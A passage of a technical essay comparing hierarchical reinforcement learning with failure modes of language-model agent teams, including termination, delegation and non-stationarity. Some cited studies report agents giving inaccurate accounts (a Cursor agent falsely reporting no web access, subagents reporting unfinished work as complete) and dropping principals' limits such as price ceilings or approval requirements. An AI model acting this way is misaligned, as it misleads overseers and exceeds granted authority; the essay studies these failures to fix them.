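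Extra information doesn't help if the list of subtasks is the problem. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Chua, Lei and Lee, 2021) shows this with a room that has two exits. In rough outline, the agent has 100 time steps, starts 50 steps from each exit, and earns 1 for every step that remains once it reaches either one. It can walk to the exit of its choice, which takes exactly 50 steps and never fails, or take a shortcut that puts it at one of the exits within two steps, with an equal chance of each. Both exits are equally good, so the best policy takes the shortcut and earns about 98.

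A manager with one subtask per exit can't do this, because it has to choose an exit before the worker sets off. If a worker sent to the left exit took the shortcut, it would end up at the right exit half the time, too far away to get back. For this worker the shortcut is worth about 0.5 × 98 = 49 and the walk is worth 50, so it walks. The agent earns about half of what it could have, even though neither worker could do its own subtask better.

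Chua and colleagues trace the loss to a gap between two travel times. One is the average time a worker needs to reach its exit under the best policy for doing so, here 50 steps. The other is the shortest time in which it could possibly arrive with luck, here 2. They write the condition as

T* ≤ (1 + γ) T_min,

so γ has to be at least 24 in this room, and their bound on the loss grows with γ. When nothing inside a room happens at random, the two times are equal, γ is zero, and the loss they describe disappears. A designer who can't remove the randomness can add a subtask, "leave by either exit", or let the manager use single actions. As Klissarov and colleagues point out, single actions can always express the best policy, whereas a fixed set of options may exclude it.

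More training would not help in either example. The loss remains even when the workers have nothing left to learn, so we can compare it directly with the failures of a team of frozen language models.

Dividing a task can still help. Chua and colleagues also construct problems shaped like a branching tree, W levels deep, where a learner that doesn't know the hierarchy falls short of the best total reward by about 2^(W/2) times as much as one that does, or roughly a thousand times as much for a tree of 20 levels. But the division has to suit the task, and an experiment in *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) suggests that it takes little to spoil one.

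Lu and colleagues used TextCraft, a text-only game based on Minecraft. The player must gather materials and make a series of intermediate items to produce a target item, and earns a reward only at the end. A language model looked at example games and wrote, just once, a program that split such games into subgoals. Lu and colleagues then trained a small manager and a small worker on these subgoals. Together they completed 56% of games, against 28% for a single policy without subgoals. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the item names in the subgoals with wrong ones, in both training and testing, success fell to 9%. With every name replaced, it fell to 2%, so bad subgoals were much worse than none. Some of the damage came from the subgoals being hard to reach as well as useless, since the worker achieved only 29% of them even with a quarter of the names replaced.

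### Teams against single agents

Researchers can't calculate the best possible plan for a language-model team the way Chua and colleagues could for their room, so they compare the team with a single agent on a similar budget. One cheap and strong baseline is self-consistency, in which one model works through a problem several times and the most common answer is used. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared it with teams that software had designed. The teams did consistently worse on standard reasoning problems and on longer interactive tasks, while costing up to ten times as much. Teams designed by experts beat the automatically designed ones on one dataset and made better use of the money. Jwalapuram and colleagues blame the automatic designs for adding useless complexity, so at least part of the problem is how the software divided the work,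 rather than the use of several agents.

*PACE* (2026) pools comparisons from eight studies. On average, teams were about four percentage points behind single agents in 474 comparisons where the single agent had either several attempts or a matched budget. The gap was about one point in the 114 comparisons that controlled the amount of thinking. These averages are only indirect evidence about dividing tasks, because some of the teams were debates, in which several agents answer the same question without dividing it.

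The type of task is more informative. *PACE* reports that teams gained on financial retrieval, where agents can search in parallel, and lost on software and planning tasks that have to be done in sequence. MAXQ's formula suggests a reason. If the completion value C is the same however a worker carries out its subtask, the worker loses nothing by considering only its own part. Separate searches nearly meet this condition. In a software project, the way one agent writes its piece affects how hard the next piece will be, and a subagent that knows only its own piece will tend to finish it in the easiest way, even if that makes the next piece harder. This explanation still needs a direct test, because the ordinary overhead of passing work between agents could produce the same pattern.

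*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reports more favorable results for teams. Across 15 tasks, teams did better on the complex ones, while single agents were often just as effective on the simpler ones and cost less. The paper proposes sending each request either to a team or to a single agent, and reports accuracy gains of up to 12% and cost savings of up to 88.1%. Choosing between them makes the ready-made division of work optional, as Sutton and colleagues did when they added single steps to the hallway options.

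A bad division of a task therefore has a counterpart in HRL, which we can describe by the subtasks on offer and what each worker knows about the larger task. In both, the division rules out the best plan, or workers do their parts without regard to the rest. One HRL remedy, leaving the agent free to do the task without dividing it, has worked on language models. Telling a subagent what its result is for would be like telling the worker where the parcel is, and it takes only a sentence in the prompt.

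The match doesn't extend to the needless delegation that Ding and colleagues measured, because their orchestrator could already work alone but delegated anyway. A task division written in prose is also probably less binding than one in HRL. Chua and colleagues' worker can only succeed or fail at reaching the exit its manager named, but a subagent that reaches the other exit can report where it is, and a sensible orchestrator will continue from there.

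### Subtasks that are beyond the worker

In an option-based agent, the start set is supposed to prevent impossible subtasks. A manager that makes up its own subgoals has no start set, so it has to learn what its worker can reach in each situation.

Lu and colleagues had their manager learn to choose subgoals by testing them in simulation. They trained the worker first and then kept it fixed so that the test results would stay valid. Whenever the manager proposed a subgoal, the worker attempted it in a learned model of the game. If the worker reached it within a step limit, the manager continued from the resulting state. If not, the manager returned to the previous state, having used up one proposal. In the next update, each subgoal in a sequence of l subgoals had a weight of 1/l if the sequence ended with the target item, and zero if it failed. This weighting favours short plans and subgoals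 that the worker can reach.

To see what the manager contributed, Lu and colleagues removed it and gave the worker a fixed list of subgoals from a successful example game. Every subgoal on the list was achievable in principle, since the player in the example had achieved it. The worker completed only 24% of games this way, fewer than the 28% for a policy with no subgoals at all. A trained manager that used the same hand-designed kind of subgoal reached 58%. (The 56% mentioned earlier is for the subgoals from the language model's program.)

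The worker mostly failed when it had carried out an earlier subgoal badly and so began the next one with an unfamiliar inventory, such as far more of some material than it needed. The next subgoal on the list suited a player in the example's position but not this worker in its current state. In the language of options, the worker was outside the start set. Small failure rates also compound over a sequence. A worker that reaches each subgoal 90% of the time will reach five in a row only 59% of the time, and one that reaches each 95% of the time will do so 77% of the time.

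Lu and colleagues credit the manager with learning to propose easier subgoals that make up for the worker's weaknesses. That is plausible, but the gap between 24% and 58% doesn't isolate that effect, because a fixed list also offers no alternative after a failure. Any manager that looked at the current state could offer one, even if it had never learned what its worker found difficult.

Their method only withholds reward from a sequence that contains an impossible subgoal. A designer could also subtract reward each time a subgoal fails its test, which should steer the manager away from impossible subgoals sooner. The test would then have to be fair, because a worker still trying out random moves will miss some subgoals it is able to reach, and the manager would learn to avoid those too.

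Language-model agents make this last kind of mistake about their own abilities. In A²-Failures, Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term "undiscovered capability" for cases where an agent concludes that it can't do something because one way of doing it has failed. In one scenario, a team had to report who won the 2026 World Cup final, and only one agent, running in Cursor, could reach the web. It called its built-in fetch tool twice, and the sandbox refused both calls. The agent then told the lead agent that it had no web access and suggested asking two other agents, neither of which had it. It never tried a request from the command line, which would have worked, and the team scored zero. In another run, a Codex agent with web access used the command line and found the result, a 1–0 win for Spain over Argentina after extra time.

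The Cursor agent had too small a start set. An HRL agent that estimates its start sets from experience could make the same error after two unlucky attempts. In both cases, the agent judges what it can do from too few attempts, or from attempts of only one kind. Shekkizhar and colleagues class this as a failure that can arise only with separate principals, private information or a sandbox. The sandbox played a part here, but an agent working alone for one user could give up on a refused tool just as easily.

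Impossible subtasks also have a counterpart in HRL, though the comparison is provisional because there is little evidence about remedies. Lu and colleagues tested what a worker could do before relying on it, and this should also work for agent teams. When a team starts up, software could try each of a subagent's routes to the web or a database and write the results into the description that the orchestrator reads. Shekkizhar and colleagues also think the repair belongs in the software around the model, but they don't test one. The manager in *SCOPE* built up its own record through repeated attempts, whereas a frozen orchestrator would have to be given one in writing. The record would also need updating during the run, since a subagent that could do a job earlier may have since used up its budget or filled its context window.

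### Instructions that a subagent takes another way

A subgoal in *SCOPE* is a list of items and quantities. A fixed function returns 1 if the player's inventory contains them and 0 if it doesn't. The worker may fail to reach the subgoal, but it doesn't have to interpret it. A prose instruction has no such function, so the subagent has to work out what counts as success.

MAST has three labels for agents that do something other than what they were asked: disobeying the task, disobeying a role, and derailment. Together they make up about a fifth of all labels. In the MAST paper's main example, Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game, in which the player guesses a five-letter word that changes daily. The program took its words from a fixed list. They asked again, specifying that the game should have no fixed word bank and should pick a new word at random each day. ChatDev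 again produced a fixed list and made some new errors.

Cemri and colleagues attribute the failure to how ChatDev is designed to interpret specifications. But the second request may instead have been nearly impossible for these agents, since a program that picks real words without a stored list needs an outside source of them. The agents may have built the closest thing they could. An annotator would label the result a disobeyed task either way.

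Agents disobey their roles much less often. In ChatDev's simulated company, the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role descriptions so that only senior agents could end a conversation, and the number of programming tasks solved rose from 8 of 32 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%). The new descriptions also told the testing agent to look for edge cases, so the improvement may not come from better obedience at all.

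The choice of model makes a far bigger difference. Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT 100 times with each of two open models and used a model to label the failures. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 12 runs broke a requirement of the task. With the smaller CodeLlama-7B, 94 did, and the number of derailed runs rose from 0 to 57. The design of the team also matters, since 35 of 100 ChatDev runs with the same Qwen model broke a requirement. Both models are old by now, but the large effect of changing only the model suggests that much of the problem is how well a model follows written instructions on its own.

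Many derailments don't involve delegation. In one mathematics problem in MAST's data, a woman called Courtney says that a concert audience numbered 48, and the task is to report the number she gave. The agent instead calculated how many people she had overcounted by, and answered 8. In another problem, the agent correctly found that a man had spent $4,500 on goats and cows, but then calculated how much money he had left and gave that as its answer. Both runs come from AG2, where the agent's only partner was a program that executed its code and prompted it to continue, so no other agent had given it a subtask to misunderstand.

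Ishfaq and Melo (2026) show in *ToMAS* how common such cases are. They looked for traces in which one agent had clearly failed to take account of what another knew, believed or was supposed to do. They started with 423 traces with at least one of MAST's six labels for misalignment between agents, which include derailment, and set aside 258 from AG2's mathematics runs because the partner only ran code. They then examined 242 traces from other systems, including some outside the original 423, and found 39 clear cases. All 13 of the ChatDev traces they examined were ambiguous, often because of a setting in the framework. In one, the user had asked for a command-line program while a ChatDev setting specified a graphical interface, so the programming agent may have been following one instruction at the expense of the other.

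In some of the clear cases, agents misread each other's requests. For example, an agent in charge of Spotify asked its supervisor for an access token, which is a temporary key, and the supervisor went to fetch the account passwords instead. But MAST's percentages are not a reliable measure of how often this happens.

An instruction can also change as it passes down the chain. Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term "scope distortion" for cases where an agent passes on a job but drops, alters or broadens a limit set by its principal, such as a price ceiling or a need for approval. The receiving agent can then follow its instructions exactly and still exceed its authority. The paper includes conversation excerpts for most of its failure modes but not for this one, so it is hard to tell whether the limits were usually missing from the instructions or whether the agents received them and ignored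 them. This distinction matters a good deal for a comparison with HRL.

HRL goals can lose information too. Chua and colleagues note that in some systems a learned representation turns states into goals, and if it gives two states the same code, the goal doesn't specify which one the worker should reach. *SCOPE* includes a simple case, a version in which Lu and colleagues removed the quantities from the subgoals, so that one item of each kind was enough. For example, a birch trapdoor takes six planks, and one log makes four. The subgoal "six birch planks" requires a second log, but the subgoal "birch planks" is complete after the first, when the worker is still two planks short. Success fell clearly without the quantities.

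The objection is right about limits that never reach the worker. If an orchestrator leaves the price ceiling out of its instruction, the subagent is in the same position as the worker with four planks, and reading the instruction more carefully won't help. This part of scope distortion has a provisional *counterpart* in HRL. The remedy is to give the missing item its own place in the message. A team could use a field for spending limits that software copies from each instruction to the next, so that passing on the limit doesn't depend on a model repeating it.

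The Wordle request was different, because the prompt included the words "without having a fixed word bank". When a subagent receives the full instruction but interprets it differently than intended, the HRL parallel is only the *same outcome from another cause*. An HRL worker pursues the wrong thing because of how its designer encoded and rewarded its subgoals, and the designer can fix either and retrain the worker. A subagent's interpretation comes from its earlier training, and a frozen team can't correct it. An orchestrator could try to borrow HRL's fixed function by writing a test for each job, much as the language model in *SCOPE* wrote the function that checks subgoals, but it would have to interpret the request to write the test. If the test checked only that the Wordle program chose a different word each day, a program with a fixed list would pass.

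## Subtasks that end too early, too late or never

A subagent can understand a sensible subtask and still stop at the wrong time. MAST's three modes for this are step repetition, unawareness of termination conditions and premature termination, which together make up about a third of its labels. HRL has plenty of theory about stopping, but most of it concerns termination conditions that an agent learns, whereas developers of language-model teams usually write them by hand.

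### The cost of seeing an option through

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) uses the standard term "call-and-return execution" for the usual way of running options, in which the manager waits for one option to end before it picks another. The manager makes far fewer decisions this way, but the agent has to stick with choices that may turn out badly.

The robot might be heading for the east doorway of a room when a few slips leave it near the north doorway. The east doorway is still five steps away, so carrying on is worth about 0.47 if the robot doesn't slip again, as calculated earlier. The north doorway is worth only 0.7, but it is two steps away, so going there is worth 0.9² × 0.7, or about 0.57. Under call-and-return, the robot still walks to the east doorway, because a hallway option ends only when the robot leaves the room.

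The remedy is interruption. At every step, the agent compares Q(s, o), the value of continuing the current option, with V(s), the value of letting the manager choose again in the same state. It ends the option whenever Q(s, o) < V(s). Here Q(s, o) is 0.47 and V(s) is 0.57, so the robot turns north.

Sutton and colleagues proved that this rule never lowers the expected reward if the options and the manager's policy stay fixed and the values are correct. To see why, imagine an agent that interrupts once, in one state, and otherwise behaves as before. It swaps a future worth Q(s, o) for one worth more, V(s), and nothing that happened earlier changes, so it now does at least as well as before from every state. A second interruption, chosen using the old values, therefore leads to a future at least as good as those values predicted, and the same is true of every later interruption. The argument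 fails if the workers are still learning, because the agent may then drop a good option because of an out-of-date value.

### Why learned options shrink

The option-critic method learns the options' policies and termination conditions together, using only the reward for the task. Bacon and colleagues worked out how training should adjust a termination condition. The answer depends on the option's advantage,

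A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s).

Training applies a gradual version of the interruption rule. It lowers the probability of ending option o in state s if the advantage is positive and raises that probability if the advantage is negative.

Bacon and colleagues tried the method in the four rooms. They put the goal in the east doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved it to a random place in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, their agent recovered faster than two learners without options. Its options also tended to end near doorways, although nobody had programmed it to treat doorways as useful.

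But if the manager always picks the option with the highest value, the adjustment can only make endings more likely. V(s) then equals the largest Q(s, o), so the best option has an advantage of zero and every other option has a negative one. Errors in the estimates make endings more likely still, because another option will often look slightly better than the current one when it isn't. If the manager occasionally picks at random, the best option has a positive advantage, but only a small one.

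The task's reward doesn't keep options long either. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out that options learned purely for reward tend to disappear in the long run, because single actions can always express the best policy. An agent whose options last one step loses no reward, but its manager then decides everything, which defeats the purpose of a hierarchy.

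Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, measured how short the options became. They trained option-critic agents in the four-rooms environment in ten runs of 5,000 episodes each, then tested the result of each run on 100 episodes. The options lasted 1.46 steps on average. A typical trip of 27 steps contained 17 endings but only about seven changes of option, so after more than half of the endings the manager chose the same option again.

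### Charging for each ending

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, start from the idea that choosing an option takes computation, while following one takes very little. They subtract a deliberation cost, η, from the reward whenever an option ends. The training rule adds η to the advantage, so the sign of A(s, o) + η now determines whether endings become more or less likely.

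Suppose an option has an advantage of −0.02. Training would normally make it more likely to end, but adding a cost of 0.05 gives +0.03, so training makes it less likely to end. With this cost, training favours ending an option only if choosing afresh is better by more than 0.05. This margin also stops small estimation errors from ending options.

Longer options spread the penalty η over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its expected duration, discounted by γ per step, is 1/(1 − γκ), so its average penalty per step is η(1 − γκ). With η at 0.05 and γ at 0.99, an option that always ends after one step has a penalty of 0.05 per step. One that continues 90% of the time has a discounted duration of about nine steps and a penalty of about 0.005 per step.

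The hard part is choosing η, since a cost that is too low changes little and one that is too high keeps the agent in options it should leave. Ammoura and colleagues compared several schemes in the four rooms:

| Cost of ending an option | Mean option length (steps) | Mean trip length (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 26.6 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 1.73 | 33.0 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.33 | 30.2 |
| Falls the longer the option has lasted | 27.28 | 68.7 |
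| Depends on the state and the option | 2.99 | 19.1 |

Trips were by far the longest when options were longest, so option length alone is a poor goal. The two fixed costs made options slightly longer without shortening the trips. But trip lengths varied a lot between training runs, so the smaller differences in the last column may be due to chance.

The last row is Ammoura and colleagues' own scheme. Its cost is the gap in value between the current option and the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. An agent that learned this cost by maximising reward would set it to zero, because a cost only reduces reward. They therefore train it separately to match the gap. In a pinball game, they moved the goal after 250 episodes. Agents with the new cost succeeded in 52% of the next ten episodes, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed cost, though both figures varied widely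 across the ten training runs. When an option stops earning reward, its estimated value falls and so does the cost of leaving it, although the estimates may take a while to adjust.

*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) has the manager set an option's length when it picks the option, rather than leaving the decision to end to each step. The length can be 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to a limit. The manager also receives an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping its choices varied. If it is best to run an option for eight steps, the manager can choose eight steps once, four twice or two four times, and earn about the same. The bonus then favours using all these lengths about equally, so the manager has no incentive to settle on the shortest.

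Henaff and colleagues trained such agents on 30 billion frames of the computer game NetHack and did not see the options collapse. (The shortest length on their list was two steps, so an option could have shrunk to two steps but not to one.) The agents clearly beat agents without a hierarchy. The drawback is that the manager is again committed to its choice. If it orders 32 steps, it has to wait for all 32, whatever the worker runs into.

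### Stopping rules that leave out a case

The termination condition in a language-model team is typically a sentence in a prompt, a marker that closes a conversation, or a cap on the number of steps. No advantage signal adjusts this condition, so subtasks don't get shorter with experience. The condition can fail when a situation arises that its author didn't anticipate.

Cemri and colleagues give an example from AG2. A mathematics problem about ribbon and gift bows left out how much ribbon there was. The assistant correctly replied that the problem could not be solved without more information. Its partner program told it to keep solving and to put the answer in a box. The assistant explained again and got the same instruction. The prompt covered what to do with an answer but not what to do when a problem had none.

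An HRL designer can make the same mistake. A hallway option might lead a robot to the door of a room and end only when the robot is outside. If the door is locked, the robot will push at it until its battery runs out. A better policy for reaching the door wouldn't help. The designer has to add the missing case to the termination condition, for example by ending the option after ten steps without progress.

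Cemri and colleagues made a change of this kind when they rewrote AG2's prompt. The new version told the assistant to answer "None" if data were missing. On 200 problems, accuracy rose from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4 and from 84.25% to 89% with GPT-4o. The extra exit may explain only part of the gain, because the new prompt was also better organised and asked the assistant to verify its solution. When a team can't stop because its stopping rule leaves out a case, the failure has a provisional *counterpart* in HRL, since the part of the option, the cause and the remedy all match. However, the counterpart is an error in a hand-written option and is unrelated to the shrinkage that most research on learned termination addresses.

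### The same model in two designs

A team's design can also determine who has to notice that the work is finished. Cemri and colleagues' runs with Qwen and CodeLlama show this, because each model did the same 100 programming tasks in both ChatDev and MetaGPT. The table gives the number of runs, out of 100, with each stopping failure.

| Mode | Qwen, ChatDev | Qwen, MetaGPT | CodeLlama, ChatDev | CodeLlama, MetaGPT |
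|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| 3.1 Premature termination | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |

With Qwen, unawareness of termination conditions appeared in 94 ChatDev runs and only three MetaGPT runs. No other failure mode differs as much between the two designs. Since the model and the tasks were the same, the design must account for most of the gap. ChatDev splits the work into small conversations between two agents, each of which continues until one agent produces an agreed closing marker. The model therefore has to recognise when each piece of work is finished. In MetaGPT, the fixed sequence of roles largely determines when each piece ends.

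In exchange, MetaGPT had more early endings, with premature termination in 47 of its Qwen runs but only one of ChatDev's. Deliberation costs involve a similar tradeoff. Anything that makes ending harder reduces early endings but increases late ones, and a single setting can't remove both.

The design doesn't explain everything. MetaGPT also had 76 runs with mode 1.5 when it used the weaker CodeLlama, so an orderly sequence helped little when the model did the work itself poorly. A stronger model may work despite ChatDev's loose endings, but the evidence for this is weak. Mode 1.5 appeared only twice in the 30 ChatDev runs with the apparently duplicated labels, which seem to be runs with GPT-4o.

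A model assigned the labels in the table, and it may be less accurate on some failure modes or systems than its good overall agreement with human experts suggests. ChatDev traces are full of conversation, for example, and the model may mistake harmless polite exchanges after the work is done for a failure to stop. Such mistakes could inflate the 94, though they would have to be very common to account for the whole gap.

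The cause of step repetition is harder to identify. In a trace from HyperAgent, the planner wrote the same paragraph of reasoning twice, and the agent that searches the code proposed the same search twice. The agents never reproduced the bug they were meant to fix, and the planner decided to wait for the user's response. A better stopping rule might have ended this run sooner, but it wouldn't have given the agents a record of what they had already tried.

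### Why an early ending costs a team more

Premature termination and shrinking options both involve ending too soon, but they have different causes. Options shrink because of a bias in training, and a team with frozen weights isn't being trained, so that bias can't affect it. A team stops early because its instructions define "finished" loosely, or because the model misjudges whether the work meets that definition. Cemri and colleagues suspect that loose instructions are the cause in AppWorld, where early endings were common. A supervisor there deals with each specialist separately, and no fixed workflow shows when the job is done.

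The consequences of stopping too early also differ. When an option ends too soon, the manager observes the state and picks again, often choosing the same option, so the early stop wastes one decision. Even with options of 1.46 steps, Ammoura and colleagues' agents reached the goal in every test episode. When a subagent stops too soon but reports the work as complete in its final message, the orchestrator moves on. In the parcel example, a subagent that stops halfway across the room and reports the room empty may end the search.

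Premature termination therefore counts at most as the *same outcome from another cause*. Adding a deliberation cost to a prompt, perhaps as an instruction to persist, might reduce premature termination, but the incorrect report would remain. Anthropic's marker for partial output addresses part of the problem because it doesn't depend on the subagent's judgement, but it covers only endings caused by the turn limit. Cemri and colleagues also redesigned ChatDev to end only after an approval, which concerns checking as much as stopping.

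### Waiting for an answer

When agents work at the same time, a lead agent that has sent questions to three colleagues has to guess whether they are still busy. Call-and-return execution avoids this problem because the manager regains control only when the worker's option has ended.

Two of Shekkizhar and colleagues' failure modes are opposite mistakes about when a request is finished. In "filing with a request outstanding", the lead agent submits the work before a colleague has replied to its request. In "delegation without integration", agents fail to use the answers they receive, and some keep asking after a colleague has said the information is unavailable. In scenarios where new specialists join a company over time, this sometimes grew into endless rounds of questions across the whole team, and the team never submitted anything.

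In one legal scenario, the lead agent filed before one of its three specialists had contributed. It needed a memorandum comparing estimates of market share. The technical specialist held the expert report but was waiting for the financial analyst's figures before answering. The lead agent waited four times, received the analyst's figures and filed. When the technical specialist tried to send its assessment, the exchange had closed, so it saved its memo in a folder. The run still scored 0.95 out of 1 because the score depended only on the submitted document.

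Shekkizhar and colleagues found that larger teams file early in a larger share of runs. This can happen even if the agents are just as careful. Suppose each teammate has a 90% chance, independently of the others, of replying before the lead agent stops waiting. The lead agent then files too early in 10% of runs with one teammate and 34% with four, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. Real teams can do worse because teammates also wait for one another.

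When a wait timed out, the software sent the lead agent the same notice whether a colleague was still working or stuck in a deadlock. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that the fix belongs in the protocol and the software around the model. A regular "still working" signal would be one way to do it. Early filing can't arise in an agent that follows one option at a time, so its only possible counterpart is in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Establishing that counterpart would require evidence from agents that learn to wait for one another.

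Endless asking has a closer parallel in HRL, because a manager can also keep choosing an option that achieves nothing. A manager that is still learning will eventually stop choosing it. Suppose it values "ask again" at 0.8 and "finish without the answer" at 0.5, and each question takes five steps and changes nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a learning rate of one eighth, the update rule for options lowers the value of asking by about 5% each time. After nine questions that value falls below 0.5, so the manager finishes without the answer.

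A frozen agent has no such value to lower. It can stop itself only by responding to the text in its context window. The earlier refusals are usually still visible there, so the agent keeps asking because it fails to act on them. The outcome is the same as in hierarchical reinforcement learning, but the cause is different. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore assign this repair to the model. Developers can also set a retry limit, which is crude but doesn't depend on how the model responds to the refusals.

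### Interrupting an agent at work

An orchestrator that waits for a subagent's final message is running an option to its end, with the same risk of commitment. The subagent may spend two hours on an approach that stopped working after ten minutes. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of interruption to this problem in agents that build machine-learning models by running one experiment after another, treating each agent's session as an option.

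Li, Zhang and colleagues found that, across six set-ups, the agents' average response was 30% to 45% shorter in hours three to five of a session than in the first two hours, and improvements became rarer. The first five experiments of a session made up about 74% of its experiments but produced about 98% of its gains. The researchers therefore cap each session at five experiments. A second agent, usually from another company, then takes over the files with an empty context window, and the two alternate. Near the end, one of them reviews all the candidates and chooses which to submit.

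On 75 machine-learning competitions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 78.2% when they alternated this way, with Opus starting. The better of the two won medals in 72.4% when working alone for the same six hours. When GPT started, the pair reached 73.3%, barely better than the single model. The gain reflects the whole arrangement, including the second model, the fresh context and the final review, so we can't tell from it how much the interruptions contributed. Li, Zhang and colleagues also chose the cap of five or fewer using the same 75 competitions, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

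A fixed cap only approximates the interruption rule, because it ends a session after five experiments even if a sixth would have been the best use of the time. Li, Zhang and colleagues account for this in their theory by proving that capped sessions outperform single agents if the advantage of alternating without a cap, plus the average gain or loss from the interruptions, is positive. Checking each interruption separately would require estimates of Q and V, which a frozen team has no reliable way to get.

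Interrupting a subagent also loses some of its progress, because part of that progress is in its context window and a successor gets only what is in the files. In HRL, the state contains everything the next decision needs, so the robot that turns north loses nothing by dropping its plan for the east doorway. V should include the subagent's loss, which makes switching less attractive than the theorem for ordinary options might suggest. With this correction, staying too long with a subtask has a provisional *counterpart* in HRL, because the same commitment causes it and a form of the same remedy seems to help.

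### Training the decision to stop

The comparison with learned options would be much closer if developers trained their orchestrators to stop. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine results, and when to stop. In a collection of 84 works, 42 of them reinforcement-learning methods, Zhang found none that explicitly trained the decision to stop as of 4 May 2026. The collection is selective, so such a method may exist outside it. An orchestrator that learns from final results may also learn something about when to stop, even though its training doesn't target that decision.

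Researchers have already trained a single agent to make a similar decision. In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one language model acts as both manager and worker. On every turn it writes SWITCH or KEEP, then its current subgoal, then an action. If it writes KEEP, it copies the previous subgoal. The researchers designed this to address failures they saw in agents without explicit subgoals, such as heading for the cabinet before picking up or washing the cup, or repeating actions that have no effect.

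Training computes a separate advantage for each of the three outputs. The advantage for the switching decision compares the reward expected after the model's choice with the average expected in the same situation with the same previous subgoal. Training therefore makes KEEP more likely when continuing the current subgoal is worth more than choosing a new one, and less likely when it is worth less. This is the same comparison between Q(s, o) and V(s), used here to update a language model's weights.

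With a seven-billion-parameter model, the method completed 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and 83.3% in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. It beat the best earlier method by 6.6 and 8.3 percentage points. These results reflect the whole scheme, including better credit for subgoals and actions, so they don't isolate the value of learning when to switch. Both simulations also involve one agent in a small, well-defined environment, where it is much easier to tell when a subgoal is complete than in a large software project.

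A language model that learns from reward alone when to switch subgoals could develop the HRL failure in its original form, with options that shrink. The objective that Peng and colleagues set out contains only the task's reward and no penalty for switching, so it gives the model no direct reason to keep a subgoal for long. The model's habits from earlier training may hold subgoals together for a while. If they don't, a deliberation cost would be the obvious remedy to try. For an orchestrator, developers could base it on the time and paid-for text that every new subagent uses before it does any work.

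## What goes wrong when managers and workers learn from shared rewards

Once developers train an orchestrator on the results of its own delegations, the team can develop the problems that most of the HRL literature addresses. Records of past experience can go out of date, one way of working can replace all the others, and a single reward for the whole team can make it hard to tell which agent or decision earned it.

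### Experience that goes out of date

Suppose the manager orders the robot to move two metres east. The worker has barely begun to learn, so the robot ends up two metres north. The manager stores a record that the order "two metres east", given in this spot, leads north. A thousand attempts later, the worker reliably goes east, but the manager is still learning from the old record, which is now misleading because the worker's behaviour has changed (a problem called non-stationarity).

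One remedy is to throw old records away and learn only from fresh ones, but this is slow for a robot that needs millions of steps of practice. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu, Lee and Levine, 2018) introduces HIRO, a method that keeps the old records. The manager sets a subgoal every ten steps as a desired change in the state, such as "two metres east", and the worker earns more reward the closer it gets. Before the manager learns from an old record, HIRO replaces the subgoal in it with one that would make the current worker likely to take the recorded actions. If the worker was told to go east but went north, HIRO changes the subgoal to "two metres north", so the record matches how the worker now behaves.

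To find the new subgoal, write μ(s, g) for the action that the current worker would take in state s with subgoal g. For each candidate subgoal, HIRO adds up the squared differences between the recorded actions aᵢ and the actions the worker would take now,

Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖²,

and keeps the candidate with the smallest total. (The subgoal carries an index because it shrinks as the robot covers part of the distance.) HIRO tries ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that really happened, and eight random variations on that change. The correction is approximate. If the current worker would never move as clumsily as the old one did, no subgoal explains the recorded actions well.

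Developers of language-model teams mostly avoid non-stationarity by training only the orchestrator, as Moonshot AI does with its Agent Swarm. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats the agents that carry out subtasks as a fixed part of the environment. HRL researchers use the same remedy. Lu and colleagues, for example, trained their worker first and then froze it. Non-stationarity in a trained team is therefore a *counterpart* of the HRL problem, with the same cause and a shared remedy. It isn't specific to HRL, though, because in multi-agent reinforcement learning every agent's environment includes other agents that are still learning.

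A frozen subagent never learns its orchestrator's habits, so the orchestrator has to do all the adapting. The subagents also stay fixed only until a developer replaces them with newer models. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested such a replacement by training a small orchestrator, ParaManager, with three models as its subagents, then swapping in three larger models that it had never worked with. Its average score on four sets of competition mathematics problems rose from 82.3% to 86.5%. The best of the new models reached 84.9% alone, by majority vote over several attempts. Stronger subagents may explain the whole rise, but the swap at least did not break what the orchestrator had learned.

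HIRO's correction could in principle work for a team that trained both levels and kept its old runs. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a developer could write several candidate instructions and keep the one under which the updated subagent would most probably make the recorded tool calls. This would be of little use to current methods, which hardly reuse old runs. Most rely on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs the model several times on the same task and makes the choices from better-than-average runs more likely. These runs come from the current model, so they have little time to become outdated, but they take a lot of computation. Zhang notes that Moonshot reports up to 4,000 coordinated steps in one run of Kimi K2.6. With eight runs per task, a common group size, a single comparison would take up to 32,000 steps.

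### When the list of workers grows

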